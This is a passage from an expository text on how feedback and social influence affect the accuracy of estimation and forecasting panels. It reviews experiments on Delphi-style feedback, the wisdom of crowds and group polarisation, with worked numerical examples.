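When ω is 0, all members have equal influence on the answer, and when it is 1, the dominant member alone determines it. In a star network, one central member exchanges estimates with everyone else, and the others exchange estimates only with the centre. If the network is large and each person gives equal weight to every estimate they can see, including their own, ω is about one-third.

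Suppose the volcano panel's dominant member is chosen at random and ω is 0.25. Any of the five members below the mean would pull the panel's answer down, to between 8.6% and 9.8%. The member at 20% would raise it to 13.5%, and the member at 50% would raise it to 21.0%. If the true probability is 5%, the panel has a five-in-seven chance of becoming more accurate. Almaatouq and colleagues found more generally that when the first estimates are widely dispersed with a long right tail, or are too high on average, a panel with a dominant member is more likely than not to be more accurate than one whose members have equal influence. When the estimates are tightly bunched and too low, equal influence usually gives the more accurate answer.

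But a better chance of improving doesn't guarantee a smaller expected error. In the volcano example, the average error across the seven possible leaders is 6.4 points, the same as before, because the large increase in error when the member at 50% leads cancels the modest gains under five of the others. The paper counts how often centralised influence gives the better estimate, and acknowledges that other measures of loss could matter in other applications.

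In the published version of *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) analysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants. They report that groups were more likely to improve after interacting when a log-normal curve fitted their first estimates better than a normal one. The analysis shows that interaction helped more on questions where first estimates were skewed. It leaves open whether dominant members were the reason, because it treated any group that had interacted as having centralised influence, without measuring who influenced whom.

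Becker, Brackbill and Centola's 2017 experiment provides more direct evidence because some of its groups were real star networks. When the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations. When that answer was on the opposite side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. An organiser who singles out one prominent expert's forecast on the feedback sheet would probably take a similar risk.

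Feedback that shows only the distribution of estimates limits how much influence one panelist can gain. According to Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, people who exchange only numbers can gain extra influence by being stubborn, while people in a discussion can also gain it by talking a lot or being persuasive. They ran 100 discussions and 100 numerical exchanges, each with 20 people. Discussion improved the mean in 69% of trials when most members' first estimates were on the same side of the mean as the truth, and in 40% when most were on the other side. Numerical exchange showed no clear difference between the two cases. This fits the idea that discussion gives a lot of influence to one or two people, who are more likely to come from the larger side. The most talkative person's first answer also predicted whether the group improved,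 although talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

### When the accurate members are stubborn

Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) proved in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* that unequal influence can improve the panel's answer if more accurate members revise less, but harms it if they revise more. The best arrangement is for each member to have influence in proportion to their accuracy, measured as one divided by the variance of their errors.

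Giving the more accurate members more influence improves the average only up to a point. If two people have independent errors with variances of 1 and 2, a simple average of their estimates has an error variance of 0.75. Giving the more accurate person two-thirds of the influence lowers the variance to 0.67, but giving that person all of the influence raises it to 1, because the other person's errors no longer cancel any of theirs. If both people are equally accurate, unequal influence makes the average worse.

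The proof assumes that members' errors are independent and that no member is systematically too high or too low. A panel whose members share a mistaken assumption doesn't meet those conditions, and in such a panel the direction of the stubborn members' errors may matter most.

There is some evidence that more accurate people revise their estimates less. In their 2017 experiment, Becker and colleagues calculated what they called a revision coefficient, the correlation between the sizes of a person's error and revision, after allowing for the person's distance from the average they saw. It was 0.25 overall, and positive in all 13 groups where everyone had the same number of connections. This is close to the weak "pull of the true answer" that Dalkey saw in the RAND data. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (2023) reports the same pattern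 among clinicians making diagnostic assessments.

But the pattern isn't guaranteed. In the 2020 experiment, groups that exchanged numbers improved when their more accurate members revised less and got worse when those members revised more. Organisers can't tell which kind of panel they have in advance, or even afterwards if the truth is unknown.

### Individual error, panel error and diversity

An identity that Page called the diversity prediction theorem shows why convergence can improve members' own answers without improving the panel's. If the panel's answer is the mean and errors are squared:

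panel error² = average individual error² − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the estimates. The identity holds for any set of numbers, however people behave. Suppose the true value is 10 and four people estimate 4, 8, 12 and 20. The table shows their first answers and two possible second rounds.

| | Answers | Mean | Panel error² | Average individual error² | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
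| First answers | 4, 8, 12, 20 | 11 | 1 | 36 | 35 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 7.5, 9.5, 11.5, 15.5 | 11 | 1 | 9.75 | 8.75 |
| Everyone but the highest moves halfway | 7.5, 9.5, 11.5, 20 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 27.2 | 22.7 |

When every member moves halfway to the panel's average, the members' average squared error drops by almost three-quarters, but the panel's own error stays the same because diversity falls by exactly the same amount as individual error. If the highest member does not move and the others do, the members' average error still falls, but the panel's estimate gets worse. An organiser who checked only the members' individual accuracy would miss that neither second round improved the panel's estimate.

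Although the identity subtracts diversity from error, it doesn't imply that a panel should always preserve diversity, because diversity can't change without the individual errors changing too. In the second row, losing three-quarters of the diversity did the panel no harm because the individual errors also fell. A member who switched to a wild guess would increase both diversity and individual error, and would probably make the mean worse.

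Medians behave similarly, although the identity doesn't apply to them. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, a 2021 study of estimation, notes that if the estimates converge but their median doesn't shift, individual accuracy can improve without any gain for the group.

In Becker and colleagues' 2017 data, individual estimates improved more than their mean did. In the groups where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations over two revisions. The average individual error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, but the error of the mean fell only from 0.70 to 0.62. In control groups that answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers, the spread and the error of the mean barely changed. If all members of the connected groups had given the same weight to others' answers when revising, the mean would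 not have moved, so its smaller improvement probably came from the more accurate members revising less.

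## Whether feedback makes forecasts more accurate

Much of the recent argument about whether feedback improves accuracy concerns one experiment on students in Zurich. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found that people who saw each other's estimates agreed more and felt more confident, but that the group's answer was not significantly more accurate. Other researchers have since reported clear improvements in accuracy, in one case from the same data.

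### The Zurich experiment

Mavrodiev and colleagues calculated their revision weights from this experiment. The 144 participants sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. Each group of 12 answered six questions about Switzerland, five times each. On two questions they saw nothing between rounds, as a control for the effect of repetition alone. On another two they saw the arithmetic mean of the group's last answers, and on the remaining two they saw everyone's answers as a list and as lines on a graph. The questions rotated through the conditions, so four groups answered each question in each condition.

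Each estimate earned 1.40 Swiss francs if it was within 10% of the truth, less if within 20% or 40%, and nothing otherwise. Participants learned the true answer only after their fifth estimate. They were not paid for agreeing with each other, so those who moved towards the group were probably trying to be right.

The estimates converged strongly under both kinds of feedback and hardly at all in the control. Panel error fell only slightly. Lorenz and colleagues found no significant reduction overall, although some of their tests partly supported a small one, mainly when people saw the mean. These measurements use a logarithmic scale, so the panel's answer here is the geometric mean of its estimates.

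The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between its two middle answers, 5 if it lay outside those two but within the middle four, and so on down to 0 if it lay outside all 12. Feedback lowered this score by about one point, with a larger drop when people saw the mean than when they saw everyone's answers.

The same thing happened in case A of the drawing-pin example. The true figure, 45%, was inside the panel's first range but above its second, which stopped at 40%. Anyone who treated the second range as the range of plausible answers would have ruled out the correct figure.

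Participants also rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last estimates. Their certainty rose more with feedback than without it, whichever kind of feedback they saw.

The control groups were an imperfect comparison because their estimates were already more spread out in round one, mainly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that people give more cautious answers when they expect others to see them. If so, a panel may lose some of its spread as soon as the organisers announce that there will be feedback.

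### Why the arithmetic mean mattered

The table shows how strongly a few enormous answers skewed the first-round estimates. It covers four of the six questions and pools all 144 participants.

| Question | True value | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 300 | 338 | 1,959 |
| Inhabitants per square km | 184 | 130 | 132 | 2,644 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 170 | 174 | 838 |
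| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 4,000 | 6,039 | 135,051 |

On all six questions, the median was below the truth and the arithmetic mean was above it. Someone with a typical answer who moved towards the mean therefore moved up, in the direction of the truth, but could easily overshoot. Suppose that a person at the median sees the mean in the table and moves 30% of the way to it. On the border question they go from 300 km to about 800 km, which is much closer to the true 734 km. On the murder question they go from 170 to about 370, nearly twice the true number. (The real participants saw the mean of their own group of 12, which could be very different from the combined figure.)

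Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the mean moved estimates up towards the truth, and that other questions might give a different result. If the typical answer had been too high, the same upward shift would have made it less accurate. The small improvement among people who saw the mean is therefore weak evidence of whether they learned from each other.

The team chose the arithmetic mean because they thought most participants would not understand a geometric one. A median would have been easy to explain, and it was close to the geometric mean on most questions. It would also have made the groups less vulnerable to prank answers. A few participants entered absurdly high numbers, in some cases to see how far they could raise the group's mean, and the team removed these answers from the analysis.

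Skewed answers are common in this kind of research. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that the first estimates were consistent with a log-normal distribution on 84% of the 32 questions tested.

### The dispute over individual accuracy

Farrell (2011) objected in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that individual participants had become more accurate. He compared what they would have earned before and after seeing each other's answers, and argued that the fall in the variance of their answers had helped them. He also suggested that their confidence had risen along with their earnings.

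In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut (2011) answered for the original team that this improvement was to be expected. By the diversity identity, if panel error stays the same and the spread falls, the average individual error must fall too. The team was more worried about an outsider who consults the group, who might see several confident experts differing a little and assume that the truth lies somewhere between them. That assumption is often reasonable for independent answers but much riskier after feedback. Rauhut called the result "collective tunnel vision".

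Rauhut also pointed out that participants rated their confidence before they learned what they had earned, so learning their earnings can't have made them more confident. But this doesn't show that their confidence was unjustified. People who know that their first guess was poor, and that averages tend to be better, have good reason to trust a revised guess more. Farrell seems right that participants had some grounds for feeling surer of their own answers, and the Zurich team seems right that an outsider had little reason to trust the group's answer more than before.

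In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) then ran their own experiment, in which University of Pennsylvania students answered 16 questions twice. Some worked alone. Others worked in groups of 8 to 10, and before answering again they saw a table of one another's first estimates and confidence ratings and chatted online for 90 seconds. The experimenters paid some group members for their own accuracy and others for the accuracy of their group's median.

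Group members improved on 12 of the 16 questions under either payment scheme, while people who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. On the height of the world's tallest building (2,723 feet), the median error fell from 2,093 to 948 feet among members paid for the group's accuracy, but only from 1,770 to 1,673 feet among people working alone.

Gürçay and colleagues concluded that interaction makes a group's aggregate more accurate, but their main tests compared the errors of individual members. When they reanalysed the Zurich data this way, they found that feedback had helped there too, as Farrell had already argued and Rauhut had accepted. Gürçay and colleagues also applied the Zurich team's logarithmic measure to their own data and reached virtually the same conclusions as that measure had supported for the Zurich data. They saw no conflict between the two data sets, so most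 of the dispute appears to be about how to measure accuracy.

Once a group's members have talked, their median may be little more accurate than a member's own answer. Members paid for their own second answers earned an average of $4.60 for accuracy, and those paid for the group's median earned $4.70. The comparison is rough because these were different people. People working alone earned $3.71.

The chat allowed people to exchange reasons, so the study did not test the effect of sharing statistics alone. However, Gürçay and colleagues also tried a simple model in which each member moves towards the group's median, with less confident members moving further. The model's predicted answers were more accurate than the members' actual first answers on 94% of the questions. The median by itself could therefore have produced much of the improvement.

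The two experiments also seem to disagree about confidence, which rose in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment but showed no systematic rise in Gürçay and colleagues'. However, they measured it differently. Lorenz and colleagues asked people how certain they were, whereas Gürçay and colleagues asked group members how many others in the group would do worse than them. If everyone in a group improves, nobody has a reason to expect a higher rank, so the second result is weak evidence against the first.

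### When the panel's answer improves

The clearest evidence that sharing numbers alone can improve a panel's answer comes from a 2017 experiment by Becker and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to networks or a control group. In the decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the error of the mean estimate fell by about 11%.

The Zurich experiment could easily have missed a reduction as modest as 11%, because it had only 24 groups in each condition and its questions varied greatly in difficulty. Its panel error also fell slightly, so the two sets of results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them.

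Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Reply to Bruggeman*, attribute the gain in decentralised groups to the more accurate members giving more weight to their own estimates. Gürçay and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their chat groups, where the most accurate member changed less than the others on 12 of the 16 questions and the least accurate changed more on all 16. Even so, on every question the groups' second answers were less accurate than their best member's first answer. That is a harsh standard, because an organiser who doesn't know the truth can't identify the best member.

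An ordinary Delphi panel counts as decentralised here because every member sees the same aggregate. Becker and colleagues' result therefore gives some reason to expect distribution-only feedback to improve accuracy slightly, if the members who keep their answers are on average more accurate than those who change them.

### Answering before or after seeing the others

In all of these experiments, people gave a first answer before they saw anyone else's. Frey and van de Rijt removed this safeguard in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020). Participants answered one after another, choosing between two options, and in one condition they could see how often earlier participants had chosen each option.

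Participants in eight laboratory sessions answered 30 such questions. People working alone were usually right on 25 of them. According to Frey and van de Rijt's appendix, the majority was right on those 25 questions in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently, and in 160 of 200 when they could see earlier choices. Yet individuals who saw earlier choices were right more often than those who answered independently. Most of them benefited from copying, but in some groups the first few people were wrong and the rest followed them.

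The same thing happened online in groups of 100. Later participants eventually corrected the early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones the majority stayed wrong until the end.

Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, offer a model that reproduces these results as well as those of groups whose members answer simultaneously:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − w) × independent accuracy + w × S(share of others who are correct)

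Here w is the weight people give to others' choices, and independent accuracy is the chance of being right without seeing those choices. The function S exaggerates majorities. For example, if 60% of the others choose an answer, a person who relied entirely on them would choose it 69% of the time.

With w = 0.5, a simultaneous group that starts with 60% of its members correct rises to about 65% after one revision and 68% after two. A group that starts at 45% falls to about 43% and then 40%. In the model, strong influence leads some groups to end up mostly right and others mostly wrong, even on the same question. Groups end up mostly wrong less often when everyone answers independently first, because they then start from all members' own judgements instead of those of the first two or three.

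A forecasting website that shows people its current median before they enter a forecast is therefore more like Frey and van de Rijt's sequence than like a Delphi panel. Hiding the median from each person until they have entered their own forecast is an easy precaution.

### Difficult and misleading questions

An independent first round doesn't help much if most members make the same mistake. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, ran a Delphi-like experiment on 52 students. The students answered five questions ten times each and saw only the distribution of answers from others in their network. A right answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6, and a wrong answer earned none.

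About 90% of the people whose first answer was right were also right in later rounds. Most of the learning came from people who at first said they didn't know, since about 50% of them were right by the last round, compared with only about 25% of those who started with a wrong answer.

Some of the questions had a wrong answer that looked obviously correct, such as a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. These were classed as tricky rather than merely difficult. Many people answered them wrongly and confidently, and feedback made the answers less accurate. Members can't tell from a histogram whether the others have seen through a trick or fallen for it.

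Frey and van de Rijt's results on their five hardest laboratory questions seem to show the opposite. Most people working alone got these questions wrong, but majorities were right in 57.5% of cases when people could see earlier choices and 35.0% when they could not. With only 40 majority answers in each condition, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075). The difference was clearer in online groups of 100, where 30% were correct with earlier choices visible and 9% without. Online groups of 15 showed no benefit.

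The order of answering explains part of this. If most people are wrong on their own, a large independent group will almost always have a wrong majority. A sequence sometimes starts with a few correct answers by luck, and later people may follow them. But luck can't easily explain why individuals in the laboratory also did better on these questions, with 56.8% of answers correct instead of 40.7%. The model predicted the opposite. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that early correct answers may have led others to notice something they had missed.

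### From trivia to forecasts

Most of these experiments used questions whose answers somebody could have looked up. When a panel makes a forecast, nobody knows the answer yet, and a single outcome usually can't show whether a probability was right. If a panel gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable, so researchers have to score many forecasts together.

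A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast 40%, 60% and 80%, see the mean of 60%, and revise their forecasts halfway towards it, to 50%, 60% and 70%.

| | Average individual score | Score of the panel's mean |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens: before feedback | 0.187 | 0.160 |
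| The event happens: after feedback | 0.167 | 0.160 |
| It does not happen: before feedback | 0.387 | 0.360 |
| It does not happen: after feedback | 0.367 | 0.360 |

The members' average score improves by 0.02 whether or not the event happens. A study that measured only individual scores would find that feedback improved these forecasts, although nobody learned anything about the event and the panel's forecast did not change.

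The Delphi method's record is favourable but hard to interpret. According to Gürçay and colleagues, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found Delphi more accurate than independent groups in most of the studies that compared them. Delphi also outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied with them in two. A later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl found that feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments.

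A count of studies doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The result also depends on what the Delphi panel is compared with. If it is compared only with its own first round, any improvement could come from panelists reconsidering their estimates rather than from the feedback. In RAND's small trial, which included a control where panelists repeated their estimates without feedback, feedback brought no advantage in accuracy.

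Some evidence comes from real forecasting. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues reported in 2014 that groups were more accurate than people working alone in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. But group members shared information and reasons, motivated each other and corrected obvious mistakes, so the tournament doesn't show what the groups would have gained from seeing a median. Becker and colleagues ran a financial forecasting experiment, reported in Becker's 2018 dissertation, that included a control group without social information. Becker concludes from the dissertation's two experiments that social influence can improve both individual and group accuracy under the right conditions. However, the financial experiment concentrated on individual accuracy, which is easier to improve than group accuracy.

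The mechanism behind Becker and colleagues' gain may also be weaker for forecasts. In a trivia experiment, a few people may keep their answers because they know roughly how many murders Switzerland registers. On a question about the distant future, nobody may have such knowledge, and those who keep their answers may simply be committed to a theory. The gains on trivia questions are therefore an optimistic guide to how much feedback can improve long-range forecasts.

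### Which results still conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears once the studies are arranged by what people saw and whose accuracy the researchers measured.

| Experiment | What people saw | Members' own answers | The panel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | The mean or all answers, after answering alone | More accurate | Little or no improvement |
| Gürçay and colleagues | Others' estimates and a short chat, after answering alone | More accurate on most questions | Said to improve, but the main tests used members' errors |
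| Becker and colleagues, decentralised networks | The mean of their contacts' answers, after answering alone | More accurate | Slightly more accurate |
| Frey and van de Rijt, 25 easier laboratory questions | Earlier choices, before answering | More accurate | Less often correct |

Members' own answers improved in every row of the table, so the safest prediction is that feedback will improve individual answers to questions that people can answer reasonably well. Its effect on the panel's combined answer is much harder to predict, because it depends on which members keep their original answers, whether the typical answer is above or below the truth, and whether the organisers show a median or a mean that a few extreme answers have inflated.

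Almaatouq and colleagues point out that organisers can check one of these conditions, the skew of a group's first estimates, as soon as the estimates are in, without knowing the true answer. They also note that similar questions tend to produce similar distributions. An organiser who regularly asks the same kind of question could therefore use past rounds to decide what to show the panel. However, their analysis covered only quantities that can't be negative, and probabilities also have an upper limit.

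The effect of incentives is still unclear. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes an experiment in which people paid for their own accuracy converged on the group's mean, and the group became less accurate. When they were paid for the group's accuracy, their answers became more diverse and the group did better. Gürçay and colleagues also expected group rewards to help, but found no consistent difference between their two payment schemes. The groups in Gürçay's experiment could talk, which may have mattered more than the payments, but neither experiment tested this.

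### Agreement as evidence

When a dozen people independently give similar answers, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but it is much weaker evidence if they had already seen the panel's median, because they would probably have converged on the median even if it were wrong.

Suppose that feedback makes 95% of panels converge when their median is accurate and 90% when it is badly wrong. Seeing a panel converge should then raise the odds that its median is accurate by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the odds were even before, the probability rises from 50% to about 51%.

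When forecasters move closer together after seeing the panel's mean, statistical formulas can overstate how precise that mean is. For 12 independent forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the mean, which estimates how much it would vary between such panels, is 20/√12, or about 5.8 points. If everyone then moves halfway to the mean, the standard deviation falls to 10 points and the same formula gives about 2.9. The mean is still as uncertain as before, because it hasn't changed. The formula no longer applies because it assumes independent forecasts, and the revised forecasts all depend on the first-round mean.

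Confidence ratings have a similar problem. In the Zurich experiment, people became surer of their answers as they converged, even though their range of estimates shifted so that the truth lay closer to its edge. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in a group that is biased from the start, where members cluster more tightly around the wrong value and appear to agree. An organiser who averages confidence ratings from the last round, or uses them to weight forecasts, may be rewarding people for moving towards the median. Ratings from before the feedback avoid this, but they are often a poor guide to accuracy for other reasons.

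A change in the median can be slightly more informative to an outsider than a fall in the spread. If the more accurate members tend to hold firm, the median should move towards their answers, as the mean did in Becker and colleagues' decentralised groups. But the median also moves towards members who hold firm only because they are stubborn. To judge how uncertain a panel is, readers need the spread of its first answers, which organisers can easily publish next to the final median.

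## Group polarisation and its explanations

In group polarisation, a group's average moves further in the direction it already leaned. Most of the classic evidence for this comes from small groups that talked face to face. The effect first appeared in research on risk, where common sense suggested that discussion would make groups more cautious.

### From risky choices to attitudes

Stoner's (1961) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, used stories about people choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one. In a typical dilemma from this research, a football captain can choose a safe play that will tie the game, or a risky one that will win it if it works and lose it if it doesn't. Participants give the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option, from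 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, or refuse the risk, which counts as 10 in 10. They answer alone, then discuss each dilemma in a group and agree on a joint answer. Stoner found that groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone, which became known as the risky shift.

A later experiment gives an idea of its size. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan (1970), in *Pessimism-Optimism and Risk Taking in Individual and Group Contexts*, used ten of these dilemmas with students at the University of Mannheim. In seven groups of four, the lowest chance of success that members would accept fell from an average of 51% to 40% after discussion. Students who answered again without discussion stayed at about 50%. The group members' average was still 40% when they answered privately afterwards, so they had probably not given in merely to reach agreement.

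"Risky shift" turned out to be a poor name because groups became more cautious on some dilemmas. In 1968 Stoner himself produced cautious shifts with rewritten stories. Groups seemed to go further in whichever direction their members already leaned.

Moscovici and Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect extended beyond risk. They asked 140 male secondary school students in France how far they agreed with statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, on a scale from −3 to +3. The students answered alone, discussed each statement in small groups until they agreed on a position, and then answered alone again. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973), reports that the average score for de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18 and the average for Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09, so the students' mild liking of de Gaulle and mild dislike of Americans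 both grew stronger. In these and similar studies, the shifts persisted when people answered privately after the discussion.

### Calculating a polarisation score

On a scale with a neutral point, the calculation is simple:

polarisation score = d × (mean after − mean before)

Here d is +1 if the first mean is above the neutral point and −1 if it is below. The score for de Gaulle is 1.18 − 0.90 = 0.28. For Americans it is −1 × (−1.09 + 0.61) = 0.48. Both scores are positive, which means polarisation, but both shifts are smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale.

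A positive score doesn't mean that any member has become more extreme. Lamm and colleagues' review gives this example of a four-person group on a scale from −5 to +5:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | +5 | +5 |
| Member B | +2 | +2 |
| Member C | +1 | +1 |
| Member D | −2 | 0 |
| Group mean | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Average distance of members from neutral | 2.5 | 2.0 |

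The polarisation score is 0.5, although the only person who moved went from mild disagreement to neutrality, so members are on average less extreme than before. Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the published evidence likewise reflected a minority moving towards the majority. In most of the experiments, groups had to reach a unanimous answer, which puts pressure on anyone who disagrees.

Researchers also differ in whose lean they use. Some measure whether each group moves further in the direction of its own first mean, which the review calls extremisation. Others measure whether groups move in the direction that the whole sample favoured. If the sample's mean is 0.82 and one group's mean goes from −0.5 to −1.0, that shift counts as evidence for the effect under the first measure but against it under the second.

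### Persuasive arguments

According to persuasive arguments theory, people shift because they hear new arguments during discussion. Any question has a pool of arguments on both sides, and each person knows only some of them. If most of the pool favours one side, most people will already lean that way before they meet. Most of the arguments they then hear for the first time also favour that side, so they lean further.

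Suppose four people are discussing whether to build a bridge. Each knows two arguments in favour that nobody else has thought of, and all four know the same argument against. After they share these, each knows eight arguments in favour and one against. If all four had started with the same two arguments in favour, they would have learned nothing from each other, and the theory predicts that they would not have shifted. The predicted shift therefore depends on how many arguments are new to the listeners as well as on which side has more.

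An experiment that Myers and Bishop published in 1971 provides some direct support for this. In the discussions, 76% of the arguments favoured the side that most participants already preferred, and polarisation was greater where that share was higher. However, this is a correlation, and groups with more lopsided opinions would probably have more lopsided discussions whatever caused the shift.

The simplest version of the theory predicts no shift when people see positions but no arguments. In a more flexible version, someone who sees a surprising position may try to work out what could justify it, and may then persuade themselves. This version predicts a shift when people have time to think and know enough to come up with reasons. Two studies from the 1960s reported risky shifts in people who wrote out arguments on their own, but later attempts to replicate the result failed.

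### Social comparison

Social comparison theory explains the shift by what people learn about each other's positions. Most people want to be at least as close as everyone else to the position their group admires. When they answer alone, they tend to assume that others are more moderate than themselves. When they see the group's answers, they learn that some others are closer to the admired position, so they shift their own answers to match or go beyond them.

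In a group that admires boldness, a member who would accept a 40% chance of success may consider that daring until several others say 30%. That member then has a reason to go down to 30% or lower, while a member who already said 20% has no similar reason to go up. Because the less bold members revise more, the mean moves in the direction the group values. This is an example of the covariance between revision and first answers described earlier.

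The theory predicts a shift even when people see only each other's positions, because those are what they compare. But they must also see one direction as better. Which direction that is would be fairly clear to a group of de Gaulle's supporters, but much less clear to a panel forecasting rainfall.

### Evidence for the two explanations

In ordinary discussions, people hear each other's arguments and positions together, so it is hard to tell which causes the shift. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments are enough to explain it, against Sanders and Baron. They thought that social comparison motivates the shift and arguments only make it easier.

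Groups that start out evenly divided can be used to test social comparison against persuasive arguments as explanations of polarisation. Social comparison implies that each camp will move further towards the position it values, so the gap between them should grow. If persuasive arguments matter more, the gap should shrink because each camp hears the other's reasons. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap shrank greatly. The usual group polarisation also occurred, but it was small by comparison. This result favours persuasive arguments. It also suggests that discussion is more likely to reduce a division between camps than to create one, at least among students who have no long-standing quarrel.

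Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis combined 33 effects from 21 articles. The figures usually quoted from it are average correlations of about 0.75 in tests of persuasive arguments and 0.44 in tests of social comparison. Isenberg concluded that the two processes work together and that arguments usually have the larger effect. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, which covers eleven experiments, most of them in West Germany, also found somewhat more support for persuasive arguments.

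These correlations are large, but they don't measure how far people move. A small shift can produce a high correlation if nearly everyone in one condition shifts and nearly everyone in the other doesn't. The two averages also come from different experiments. A study that gives people ten well-chosen arguments differs from one that shows them a few numbers in more than the theory being tested, so the ratio of 0.75 to 0.44 is a poor guide to how much each process contributes in a real panel.

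People may also persuade themselves by repeating their views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members discussed an issue and how often they heard others discuss it. Repeated expression made attitudes more extreme, especially in groups whose members adopted each other's arguments. Forecasting panel members who have to restate their reasons in every round might be affected similarly, though the study concerned attitudes, not forecasts.

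### Averaging and majority rules

A group can polarise without any special psychological process. If 60% of people prefer a risky option and randomly chosen groups of five decide by majority vote, about 68% of the groups will choose it, so voting alone makes the groups look bolder than their members.

The same can happen on a scale. If five people start at −3, +1, +2, +2 and +2, their mean is 0.8 but their median is 2. If they settle on the median, which no majority would vote to raise or lower, the polarisation score is 1.2. This skew is common when a group leans strongly to one side, because the end of the scale is close on that side and dissenters can be far away only on the other. Zuber, Crott and Werner argued in 1992 that such rules, applied to members' first preferences, could explain the shift without reference to the arguments members exchanged.

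Friedkin (1999), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, started from averaging instead, and argued that unequal influence among members commonly shifts a group's mean. For example, if the four members in the table, at +5, +2, +1 and −2, had equal influence, they would settle on their mean of 1.5. If the member at +5 had 40% of the influence and the others had 20% each, they would settle on 2.2. If the member at −2 had the 40% instead, they would settle on 0.8.

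*Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, a later book chapter by Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), defines a choice shift as any change in the group's mean after interaction. Both results are choice shifts, but only the move to 2.2 is polarisation. Unequal influence alone should produce shifts in both directions, so explaining polarisation this way requires a further assumption, such as that people with extreme positions on the favoured side have more influence. This is plausible, since people with extreme positions tend to be more confident. In one experiment by Doise, group members described the most extreme person as unusually influential, but they had just watched the group move in that person's direction and may have inferred the influence from that shift.

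A majority rule or a set of influence weights describes where the group ends up, but not why anyone gave way. Member D may have moved because A, B and C had three times as many arguments, in which case the majority rule and persuasive arguments theory describe the same event. They differ when everyone starts on the same side. Any average of +1, +2 and +3 must fall between +1 and +3, as must the result of a majority rule, so neither can explain a group that finishes at +4.

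Pooling information can cause group polarisation. Sobel explains in a theoretical paper on group decisions that people with limited private information may each prefer a moderate answer, then become more confident in a stronger one when they combine what they know. For example, three doctors might each think a patient has a 50% chance of an infection. Each then runs a different, independent test that alone would raise the probability to 70%. The odds after one test are 7 to 3, and after all three they are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The doctors would be right to go from 70% to 93%, but an experimenter who looked only at their answers would call it polarisation. They might not need to discuss the results if they knew that they had all started at 50% and that the tests were independent.

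### The reference point for a probability

An attitude scale has a marked neutral point, but the 50% midpoint of a probability scale isn't usefully neutral for most forecasts. Relative to 50%, the earlier volcano panel's median of 3% leans towards "no eruption", so polarisation should lower it. But suppose the organisers recruited the panel from volcanologists who had publicly warned about this volcano, and that geologists in general would say 0.5%. Relative to that figure, the panel leans towards "high risk", so polarisation should raise its median.

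| Possible reference point | A median of 3% leans towards | Polarisation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the midpoint of the scale | Low risk | A fall |
| 5%, the level at which the authorities would evacuate | Low risk | A fall |
| 1%, the share of similar volcanoes that erupt in ten years | High risk | A rise |
| 0.5%, the median among geologists in general | High risk | A rise |

The midpoint, 50%, is the easiest choice to defend because nobody has to estimate it, but it can give contradictory predictions about a single belief. Suppose a volcano has a 3% chance of erupting for the first time in any ten years, and so about a 78% chance over 500 years. If the panel polarises away from 50%, it will lower its ten-year estimate and raise its 500-year estimate. As long as the members think the danger is constant over time, no single change in their view of the volcano could do both.

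Pooled information also moves people away from what they believed before they saw their evidence, not away from 50%. Suppose three volcanologists all start from a base rate of 10%, and each has one independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 2.25, so all three together raise the odds from 1/9 to about 1.27. The correct combined estimate is therefore about 56%, even though everyone began well below 50%.

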